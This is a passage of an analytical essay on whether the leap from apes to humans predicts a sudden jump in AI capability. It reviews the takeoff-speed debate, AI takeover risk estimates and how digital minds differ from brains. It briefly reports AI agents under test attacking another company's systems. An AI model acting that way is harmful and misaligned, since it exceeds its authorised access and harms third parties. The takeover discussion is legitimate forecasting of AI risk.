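Cantlon and Piantadosi think the whole gap comes from a smooth increase in information capacity, which is how much information a brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. Their best evidence comes from tasks that have little to do with any human speciality. In one, an animal sees three objects and finds food under the odd one out. To reach 90% accuracy, monkeys needed 3,508 trials and chimpanzees 2,208. Children aged three to five needed about 203, and six-year-olds 96.

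They also explain how a small increase in capacity could have large effects. A learner has to hold at least four items in mind to notice that ABAB repeats, because neither AB nor ABA contains a full repetition. Analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also need four items. So an animal whose memory grew from three items to four could detect a whole class of patterns that it could not detect before. This would be a threshold effect of the kind Bostrom's comparison suggests.

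But chimpanzees seem to have passed this threshold, at least in one respect. After a year of practice, they could remember the positions of five numerals flashed on a screen about as well as people could. If room for four items were enough, chimpanzees should be good at analogies. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that what matters is how well memory works together with the rest of the mind, but they admit that capacity in this broader sense is hard to measure directly, and without a measurement nobody can check where the threshold lies.

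They also appeal to a theorem in computer science. A computer whose memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer can recognise only simple patterns, while one with more memory can handle nested ones, such as a sentence inside a sentence. However, the theorem is about inputs of unlimited length. Every brain has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking the theorem puts people and apes in the same class. It illustrates well how more memory can bring new abilities, but it isn't evidence that this happened in our ancestors.

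The capacity theory fits the toddlers' ordinary scores on physical tasks, because it predicts that children pull ahead of apes from about age three, as their capacity grows. The cultural theory also predicts this, because by then children have learned more from other people, so testing older children would not by itself show which theory is right.

### Henrich and the collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the difference mainly to factors outside the individual. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he argues that human brilliance comes from communities that share information across generations. In this process, called cumulative culture, each generation learns from the last and adds to its knowledge.

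In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes a feedback loop between culture and genes. Once a group knows how to cook or make good tools, those who learn well from others have more surviving children. Natural selection then favours bigger brains and better social learning, which allow the group to learn still more. If this is right, some of our achievements came before the modern brain and helped to produce it, whereas in Bostrom's argument the brain came first.

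It is hard to explain how the loop started. Natural selection favors a large brain only if there is plenty to learn, but there is plenty to learn only if earlier brains were large enough to discover and remember it. Henrich suggests that the loop could start because our ancestors lived on the ground. This freed their hands for tools and exposed them to predators, so they lived in larger groups, where there were more people to copy and more relatives to help feed slow-growing children. He admits that this explanation is speculative.

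As evidence that individual intelligence is not enough, he cites European explorers who died where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, the home of the Yandruwandha people. They ate nardoo, as the Yandruwandha did, but they don't seem to have learned the whole method of preparing this fern, which contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Both men wasted away while eating large amounts of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The 129 men who died on John Franklin's Arctic expedition had better equipment, but they also died in a region where the Inuit raised families.

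The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals, so knowledge must have made much of the difference, though not necessarily all of it. More than a hundred sailors arrived together, which may have been too many for the land to feed, and Henrich chose striking failures. The stories also compare people with the right knowledge to people with the wrong knowledge, so we can learn nothing from them about a human mind with none.

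Cross-cultural studies cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science found that having a concept of exact numbers depends on having words for them. Psychologists had long assumed that everyone has this concept. An ability that seems to be a natural part of the human mind can be something people invented and passed on.

### Tasmania and the long wait

If knowledge belongs to groups, small groups should have trouble keeping it. Henrich tested this idea in 2004 using Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmania's few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Aboriginal people. Archaeological finds suggest that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped doing both.

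In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and a lucky or talented learner sometimes surpasses the model. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

Skill therefore improves only if ln N + 0.577 is greater than α/β, which measures how hard the skill is to copy. The population needs about 1,700 learners if α/β is 8 and about 4,550 if it is 9. A society of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, even with no change in anyone's brain.

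Other researchers dispute that this happened in Tasmania. Some of the missing tools may have been invented on the mainland after the sea rose, so Tasmanians never had them. Giving up fish may have been sensible if seals and shellfish provided more fat. In some comparisons of hunter-gatherers, the complexity of a people's tools is also more closely related to the risks of their environment than to population size. The model shows that a population can lose skills without losing intelligence, but the evidence that population size caused such a loss in Tasmania is weak.

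The long delay before rapid technical change is better evidence that a modern brain was not enough to produce it. People with roughly modern anatomy lived about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, after about 96% of our species' history had passed. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) narrows down what was missing. It found that sequences of signs left by some of the first hunter-gatherers in Central Europe could encode about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia. People could make such a system more than 30,000 years before they used one to keep accounts.

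Accumulating culture may not explain the whole delay. The shape of the human braincase kept changing until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the earliest members of our species may have had slightly different brains from ours. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the ice-age climate had hindered it.

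### Learning what no one could invent

Animals have traditions too. One influential hypothesis is that apes learn from each other only what each could have worked out alone, while people can learn things no individual could invent in a lifetime. Two experiments from March 2024 challenge this hypothesis.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and let the drawer close. None of them managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and over the next two months 14 others learned the trick. The more often chimpanzees saw it done, the sooner they tended to learn it. There were large differences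 between individuals, though: Rachel succeeded after watching 9 times, while Renate watched 406 times and never did.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, used a box that opened only if a bee pushed a blue tab out of the way and then a red one. Bees without a demonstrator never opened it, even in a colony that had 72 hours of access. The demonstrators learned only because the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. But 5 of the 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned the whole sequence. All five had a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, which may have combined the two steps into one.

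Neither experiment shows exactly what the animals copied. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the chimpanzees learned the actions themselves or just which objects mattered. But if a bumblebee, with about a million neurons, can learn something it could not discover alone, then this ability can't be what set our ancestors apart. Cumulative culture needs learners to add a step and pass it on many times over, which neither experiment tested. Bridges and colleagues point out that bumblebees have little opportunity to build such a culture, because colonies in temperate regions die out each year and inexperienced queens start the next ones. Chimpanzees live for decades alongside their young, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

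Making stone tools may be closer to the limit of what chimpanzees can learn. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023) reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn the skill even after full demonstrations. Four animals are too few to support a conclusion about the whole species, but our ancestors were making such tools more than two million years ago, with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's.

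The evidence on language has become less clear. *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) reports that wild bonobos combine calls so that one changes the meaning of another, as "bad" does in "bad dancer". In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* (2025), Townsend concludes that our ancestors were already combining calls extensively at least 7 million years ago.

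Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, then ran the 2025 study's method on random data in which calls had no meaning. The method found at least one significant result in 34.5% of the runs, and in 84.3% when they kept the gaps in the original data. When they shuffled the labels on the real calls, about 26% of the shuffled versions separated the types of call at least as well as the true labels did. The 2025 study is therefore no longer good evidence that bonobos combine meanings, though these results don't show that they can't. *Utterance evolution*, a 2026 review, still describes several ways that chimpanzees and bonobos combine calls. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (2025) casts more doubt on such claims about animals in general, and suggests that some apparent combinations are two separate messages in quick succession.

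### A brain able to hold it

An obvious objection to Henrich is that culture requires a brain that can absorb it. Chimpanzees in sanctuaries live surrounded by human technology and learn almost none of it. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that learning from others is often harder than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace, and that apes fall short of children even when the apes get more direct teaching. Henrich can accept this, since his feedback loop includes genetic changes that made people better learners. The dispute is about how much a human brain could do without culture.

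| | Without human culture | With human culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ape brain | Wild apes | Kanzi |
| Human brain | Nobody | Almost everyone |

No one can ethically fill the empty place in the table. Penn and colleagues cite a thought experiment by the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy about a child who grows up alone on a desert island. Tomasello and Rakoczy expect the child's mental skills to differ little from an ape's. Penn and colleagues expect a large difference because they think the ability to compare relations is innate. The few real cases of children who grew up in isolation can't settle the disagreement, since those children had also suffered severe neglect.

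The other three places show that brain and culture depend on each other. With human culture, Kanzi reached roughly a toddler's level with sentences, while most children reach adult speech. How much culture adds therefore depends on the brain, and there may be no fixed share of human success due to either. A better brain could have been essential and still have had modest effects for most of the past 300,000 years, when there was little for it to learn.

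## Whether human evolution predicts a jump in machines

Only a few million years of evolution separate apes from people, however much of the difference we attribute to culture. Using this to forecast a similar jump in AI is an argument by analogy, and it works only if whatever made the human leap abrupt is also present when companies build machines.

### A chain reaction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the strongest version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that our ancestors' brains grew gradually, and that ours is a larger and slightly improved version of a chimpanzee's, with no special engineering module to explain the moon landings. Yet an enormous gap in achievements opened quickly by evolutionary standards. They think the same could probably happen with AI, even if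 its progress looks smooth on a chart.

Their model is nuclear fission. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation, and adding uranium raises it smoothly. The table shows what happens to 1,000 neutrons when the factor is just below one and just above it.

| Generations | Neutrons at a factor of 0.99 | Neutrons at a factor of 1.01 |
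| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 366 | 2,705 |
| 500 | 7 | 145,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 21 million |

The two factors differ by about 2%, but one reaction dies out and the other runs away.

A runaway reaction can still be slow. If each generation has 1.01 times as many neutrons as the last, the number of neutrons takes 70 generations to double. Generations of neutrons usually last a tiny fraction of a second, but if each lasted a year, doubling would take 70 years. So even if AI passed a threshold of this kind, the speed of change would also depend on how long each generation lasted.

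There can also be signs that a threshold is near. If the factor k is below one, each starting neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting itself. That total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so physicists who track it can see the threshold coming. Nobody knows what to track for intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know which change carried our ancestors over the threshold, or how far AI is from one. They say a model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take a new design and a decade of research.

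Size alone is not much of a guide to whether machine intelligence will jump. If an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right, OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That equals five or six successive increases, each proportionally as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. AI can evidently go through such increases very fast, but we can't tell from the comparison with brains which of them should matter most.

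Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that language and science, which may have been thresholds for our ancestors, might not be thresholds for AI, because AIs had some of both from the start. They suggest other candidates, such as long-term memory and the ability to build better AIs. This makes the argument harder to refute but less informative, since it no longer predicts where the break will come.

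### What natural selection rewarded

The main objection predates the book: Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology because natural selection wasn't favoring those abilities. The skills that help a chimpanzee survive overlap only slightly with those of an inventor, though that overlap is why people eventually evolved. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at building up knowledge could therefore have gone unmade for a very long time. Once circumstances changed and such abilities became advantageous, selection could make those changes quickly.

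Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection might fail to favour a skill as valuable as teaching. Selection can't favour a skill for benefits that only reach distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human knowledge goes to groups. An ape that taught its neighbours would gain little. A mutation that made apes better teachers but also made them need more food could easily have died out, even if it would eventually have led to farming.

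Unlike natural selection, AI developers are always looking for abilities that make their systems more useful. If a simple change would make an AI much more useful, they should find it while the AI is still weak. Christiano argues more generally that progress tends to be smooth on whatever measure people or natural selection are optimising, but can be abrupt on other measures.

As a toy example, suppose that usefulness equals general skill multiplied by cultural skill, that both start at 1, and that each step of improvement adds 1 to one of them. If natural selection improves only general skill for the first 18 steps, usefulness reaches 19 × 1 = 19. When selection then starts to reward cultural skill, a single step doubles usefulness to 38. A developer who checks usefulness at every step would divide the effort evenly and reach 10 × 10 = 100 after the same 18 steps. The next step would raise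 usefulness to 110, a gain of only 10%, so the developer would see no jump even though the formula is the same.

If this is right, AI Impacts points out, selection for human-like success could have produced creatures like us but somewhat less capable, with chimpanzee-sized brains. *Homo floresiensis* may have been close to such a creature, if it made the stone tools found on Flores. Christiano expects AI to gain general ability early, in a weak form, because developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it.

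He also thinks his explanation needs fewer assumptions. The human leap looks nothing like the usual course of technology, so either intelligence is unlike other technologies or natural selection works differently from engineers, and we already know the second is true.

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said Christiano was arguing from ignorance, because he gave reasons why the human case might not apply to AI and then assumed smooth progress by default, without working out what curve AI should follow. Yudkowsky thinks we can learn from the human case regardless of what selection was rewarding. Our ancestors evolved to chip handaxes and outwit each other, and the resulting brain could also do nuclear physics. He infers that a small number of genes was enough to turn a chimpanzee-like mind into a far more general one. He concludes that there are designs where "you move a bump and get a lump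 of capability", and that AI researchers could come across one too.

He also denies that a slightly worse technology has only slightly smaller effects. He points out that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value, and that no cryptocurrency did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin. But Yudkowsky picked these examples for their abruptness, and both come from markets where the leader tends to attract most of the customers, so they are better evidence about such markets than about technology.

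Christiano replied that individual projects often make sudden gains, but the best systems in a crowded field rarely do, because their builders have already made the easy gains. His argument therefore depends on heavy investment before AI becomes transformative. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

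Yudkowsky also conceded that it was very plausible that AI would first become general in a form weaker than a human mind. He allowed that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections, might follow a smoother path than evolution did. But he doubted that this would add several years, since a company could respond to a promising result by giving the system 100 times as much computing power.

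*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defends Yudkowsky's side by picturing a landscape where each location is a possible design and its height is that design's ability. Natural selection moves only in small steps, so if ability rose suddenly, there must be a cliff somewhere in the landscape. Always climbing in the steepest direction is more likely to lead to cliffs than wandering is, so aiming directly at intelligence might even make jumps more likely. The post concludes that evolution is weak evidence for a jump in AI.

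This shows that evolution's path included a sudden jump, but not that the developers' path does. In the toy example, usefulness doubled in one step only because general skill was already so far ahead of cultural skill, and the developer never let such a gap form.

### Would developers miss the same things?

Whether AI development will have the same sudden jump as human evolution depends on why other apes lack culture like ours. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says that chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and social skills, such as reading emotions, but seriously lack cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations for this lack and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

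| Why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability | What this would mean for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The skills are of little use until other skills are near the human level | 40% | Usefulness could jump even if developers always aim for it |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly reward them | 45% | Christiano's argument applies |
| The skills are too complex to evolve until other skills are in place | 15% | Developers could add an important skill quickly once the others exist |

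Work on how faithfully animals copy each other supports the first explanation. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the skill passes through an average of 10 individuals before someone fails to learn it. At 95% it passes through 20, and at 99% through 100. The formula is the same as for neutrons below the threshold, with the chance of success in place of k. A slightly better memory could therefore have made culture much more useful. But some skills are far easier to copy than others, so our ancestors would not have become able to pass them all on at once, and the leap would have been more gradual.

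Ngo considers the second explanation the most likely. Language is useless without a listener, and a listener needs some protection against lies, so selection might well not have rewarded the first steps toward it. One objection is that altruism faced similar obstacles and still evolved in many animals, perhaps because it began among relatives. If early culture would have been even more useful, it is puzzling that it didn't evolve the same way.

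Suppose now that, in the toy example, nobody can improve cultural skill until general skill reaches 10. A developer who checks usefulness at every step still has to raise general skill first, and then the first point of cultural skill doubles usefulness from 10 to 20. Constantly looking for useful abilities doesn't prevent a jump if the useful ability isn't available until late.

Even if Christiano is right about chimpanzees, developers might also overlook useful improvements. Ngo gave only a 30% probability that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He points out that the field dismissed neural networks, which are now the basis of almost all advanced AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain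 from it.

A late discovery could matter more in AI than elsewhere because computing power keeps growing. If new ideas mainly replace computing power, the steady growth of computing power will smooth out the effect of irregular discoveries. But some ideas work better with more computing power. One that doubles performance today might multiply it by ten with a hundred times the computing power, so finding it late would bring a bigger jump. Ngo guessed, with little confidence, that AI had moved towards the situation where ideas work better with more computing power.

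He adds that developers don't design the details of a neural network. They choose what to reward, and training determines the details. They may reward whatever is easiest to measure. If they train an AI on tasks with clear scores and hope that its skills carry over to everything else, they are no longer optimising usefulness directly, so by Christiano's own rule its usefulness could change abruptly.

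Christiano still has a good answer, which Ngo himself mentions. People can make up for what an AI lacks. A system that writes well but can't check facts is useful to someone who can, whereas an animal has to be good enough at everything to survive. Developers can therefore sell unfinished versions and learn from them, but natural selection could not make similar use of half a language. So I think usefulness will usually rise more smoothly in AI than it did in our ancestors, though a gain that has no useful early form could still come suddenly.

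Ngo called Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing. The exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because his estimates were rough and covered a small part of the question.

### Learning that outlasts a lifetime

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks we already know why the human leap was sudden, and that the reason doesn't apply to machines. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to the idea that an AI's abilities will at some point start to grow much faster than its training can improve them.

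Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that knowledge disappears when they die. Their genes change only slightly from one generation to the next. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. Once culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, human knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than it had through evolution. On this account, the brain had improved smoothly all along, and knowledge grew faster because culture began to preserve learning that had mostly been lost.

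The exact inputs hardly matter, because culture would still be more than 100 times faster than evolution even if it preserved only one part in ten million. This assumes that an update in a brain is about as useful as one in the genes. Pope explains how culture could overtake evolution, but not why our species existed for so long before anyone farmed.

Pope's main claim is that AI training has no comparable waste to remove. In effect, each brain went through billions of steps of learning, and the results were lost before evolution made one small change to the design. AI companies put most of their computing power into training one large model. Researchers have tried methods with two levels of learning. In one that Pope cites, the inner level used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer, but researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner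 level.

Companies discard some work because they usually train each new model from scratch. But new models tend to use far more computing power than old ones. If each used ten times as much as the last, training all the earlier models combined would have taken only 11% as much computing power as training the newest one. Reusing all of that work would be a modest improvement, far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

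AIs also inherit human culture directly. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Farrell and Shalizi describe language models as compressed versions of an enormous body of text, including much of people's practical written knowledge. A new model therefore starts with an existing culture, whereas our ancestors had to wait for one to form.

But AIs still lose most of what they learn on the job. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports that current AI agents struggle to absorb knowledge from their work and rely instead on large collections of notes that software feeds back to them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, wrote that learning on the fly didn't work, and asked what good such learning would do if a new model replaced the old one every two months. An AI that spends a week working out how an office runs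 may leave only its notes behind, which is close to Pope's description of animals before culture.

His objection is more convincing about what AIs inherit from people than about what they could learn from each other. If a million copies of a model could permanently pool their experience, the gain might be large, but it would probably be smaller and more gradual than our ancestors' gain, because notes already preserve some lessons and companies can train the next model on records of the previous model's work.

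The economist Alex Tabarrok sees a closer parallel. In a comment quoted in Ramos's *Emergent Behavior*, he argues that human intelligence exploded over the last few centuries because people became smarter as a network, and that the same is happening with machines. He was writing about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. The first academic study of Moltbook found that 93.5% of comments got no reply. Later that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pathways AI, 1,200 agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Agents can evidently cooperate on a large scale, but that alone does not amount to cumulative culture.

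Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. AIs could speed up AI research, with the pace changing sharply once they contribute more than people do, or they could gather new training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly start a process many times faster than everything before it. He argues that we should judge these possibilities from what we know about AI, and that human evolution provides no evidence about them.

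### From ability to power

AI Impacts calls Bostrom's comparison the "hominid variation" argument and finds it weak. It agrees with Christiano about what evolution was selecting for, and also asks whether human success comes from vastly better individual minds or from groups whose members share ideas through language. It answers the related argument that larger brains bring outsized gains by arguing that if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time AI approached the human level. A jump would then require the opportunity to appear suddenly.

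It lists three questions whose answers could change this verdict: whether individual people are radically better than apes on particular measures of ability, whether such differences explain our success, and how brain size relates to important skills. The evidence for the argument is mixed so far. Children learn some simple tasks much faster than chimpanzees do, but much of our success comes from shared knowledge, and brain size is only weakly related to test scores among people.

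The comparison with apes is also popularly used to make a point about control. In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom said that intelligence explains our power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful relative to us. He gave the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends on what people do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that this leaves listeners picturing themselves as helpless without explaining how they would become so. The argument needs separate evidence that being better at some tasks would make machines generally smarter, that being generally smarter would give them aims of their own, and that they could impose those aims on people who resist.

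Brock is right about the gap. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla, and human control over gorillas depends on weapons, numbers and organisation that took most of our history to build. But the gap can be filled by naming the abilities that would give machines power. Christiano tried to do this in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He discussed the advantages AIs might have in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, each of which can be checked without reference to apes.

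### Danger without a threshold

Although Christiano is best known in this debate for expecting gradual progress, he opened the lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AIs pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the risk at roughly 50% if companies built AI as quickly as they could, but hoped it was much lower in practice because they wouldn't. He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion. He had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control in September at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

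Christiano's reasons come from AI research and have little to do with chimpanzees. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than there had been in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if AIs sped up machine learning research in the same way, and so helped produce better AIs. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. He also said that AI had moved much faster than he had expected, and that the transition had very little chance of looking smooth.

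This is compatible with his 2018 argument that developers would collect useful gains as they went along. Collecting gains this way limits how far one system can leap beyond the last, but not how quickly one improvement can follow another. Ten years of progress in a single year would be a drastic change of pace even if no model jumped ahead of the one before.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their argument that AI would cause human extinction doesn't depend on a threshold. It requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, whether quickly or slowly. They use thresholds to argue for acting soon, because waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything might leave too little time. Accepting or rejecting their reading of human evolution therefore doesn't settle whether machines would turn against us.

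### The inference that survives

The human case shows that gradual changes in brains can have enormous and fairly sudden effects on the world. Anyone who argues that steady progress in AI must have steady consequences has to explain this counterexample. I think the comparison with apes supports this much, which is close to what Bostrom originally said.

Human evolution gives much weaker support to the forecast that AI will jump when it reaches some particular level. Such a jump would require a large gain that developers can't get gradually, either because they have overlooked it or because it depends on other abilities being in place first. The most plausible candidates are lasting memory and automated AI research. Lasting memory resembles what culture did for our ancestors, but AIs start with so much human knowledge that the size of the human leap is a poor estimate of what remains to be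 gained. Automated AI research has no close counterpart in evolution, since apes never tried to design better brains. Estimates of either gain have to come from studying computers and AI systems.

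## What changes when thinking runs on computers

Moving thought from neurons to chips would change more than its speed. People can copy a program exactly, stop it, edit it and combine what several copies have learned, but they can't do any of this with a brain.

### Speed and size

Bostrom's talk lists three physical differences between brains and computers. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor runs at a billion cycles a second or more, which is at least 5 million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, but can cross a computer at the speed of light, about 3 million times as fast. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

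A computer doesn't think millions of times faster than a person, because each tick of its clock accomplishes very little. A brain has 100 trillion connections or more, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025), and they can all work at the same time. Suppose a language model has a trillion connections and needs one multiplication for each of them to produce a token, which is a word or piece of a word. A circuit that did one multiplication per tick, at a billion ticks per second, would take about 17 minutes per token. Models write faster only because their chips, like brains, do huge numbers of operations at once.

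A larger computer or a faster clock also means that a signal takes more cycles to cross the machine. Light travels 30 centimetres in one cycle at a gigahertz, so a signal needs over 300 cycles to cross a warehouse 100 metres long. In the five milliseconds between two firings of a fast neuron, a nerve signal can travel 50 centimetres, more than enough to cross the brain. Relative to its own pace, a brain therefore communicates internally faster than a warehouse full of chips. The warehouse is better suited to running many separate minds than one enormous mind at full speed.

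How fast models write is a better guide than clock speed. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model from the AI company Anthropic, writes 103 tokens a second at its highest setting. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the model writes roughly 4,600 words a minute, while an ordinary typist manages about 40. However, it spends nearly four minutes, mostly on reasoning, before it starts to answer. A 500-word answer then takes six or seven seconds. If a person would need an hour to think through and write the same answer, the model is about 15 times as fast.

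| Comparison | Person | Computer | Computer's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cycles per second | 200 | 1 billion | 5 million times |
| Signal speed (metres per second) | 100 | 300 million | 3 million times |
| Writing speed (words per minute) | 40 | 4,600 | 115 times |
| Considered 500-word answer (minutes) | 60 (assumed) | 4 | 15 times |

The advantage shrinks from a factor of millions to a factor of about 15 as the comparison gets closer to useful work. Even the figure in the last row depends on the task, since someone who already knew the answer could say it aloud in under four minutes.

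Developers also give up speed for quality. Fable 5.2 ranked first among 74 models on Artificial Analysis's index of ability, but it took 44 minutes per task, while the median for comparable models was 13. The fastest model in Artificial Analysis's *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* wrote 939 tokens a second in July 2026, but other models led on ability. Anthropic sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best models could run faster than they usually do. These speeds don't settle whether much faster thought would also be a different kind of thought.

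### Copying, pausing and editing

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Anyone with the weights can run the same model on other suitable hardware. A trillion weights at one byte each would fill a terabyte, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link could copy them in 80 seconds. By contrast, educating a scientist takes over 20 years, and the next scientist has to start from the beginning.

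Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls digital AI models "immortal" because their knowledge can outlast any particular computer. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts them with "mortal" computation, such as the brain's, in which knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost with it.

Being able to pause and resume is useful for long jobs. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reports that Anthropic gave its research agents (AI systems that work through a task by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) ways to resume after a fault, because even a small error could throw an agent off course. Engineers can also start a hundred copies from the same saved point, let each try a different approach, and keep the best result. A person who retakes an exam remembers the earlier attempts, so they can't start each one from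 the same point.

Developers can edit a model by training a copy further, testing it, and discarding it if it got worse. But nobody understands a trillion weights well enough to write in a new skill by hand, so developers mostly edit by training and then test to find out what changed. Copying a model also copies any mistakes it has learned.

### Sharing what each copy has learned

Hinton's main point is that thousands of identical copies can learn from one another's data. Each copy can study different data and work out how its weights should change, and then all of them can apply the average of those changes. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in two copies. If the first copy computes from its data that the weight should rise by 0.04, and the second computes that it should fall by 0.02, the average change is a rise of 0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51.

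This works because each weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same connections, so people have to share knowledge through words, which Hinton calls "slow and painful". In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits each time they share. *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, by alexiglad, puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits a second, so conveying a trillion bits would take between 530 and 810 years of nonstop talking. Stellar Moments reports Hinton's analogy of a thousand students who each take one course but learn the content of all thousand by sharing weights as they go.

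The comparison in bits exaggerates the advantage. Most of those trillion bits are tiny adjustments, while an expert can learn exactly what they were missing from one sentence. Averaging also dilutes what each copy learns. If one copy in a thousand learns a fact and the others have no reason to change the weights involved, averaging moves those weights only a thousandth as far as that copy did. If Hinton's students averaged their brains only once, after graduating, they would not each know a thousand subjects. Training avoids this problem by averaging the copies' changes very many times, in small steps, so that the copies stay alike.

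Hinton also thinks digital learning stores knowledge more efficiently than brains do. In a television interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, a hundredth as many as the brain, yet knew far more than any person. But chatbots are also trained on far more text than any person could read, and much of the brain deals with seeing and moving. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a chatbot needs, which suggests that brains learn more from each example.

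### The Fermat team

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete proof that a computer can check step by step, written in the programming language Lean. Dozens of copies of a Claude model wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code.

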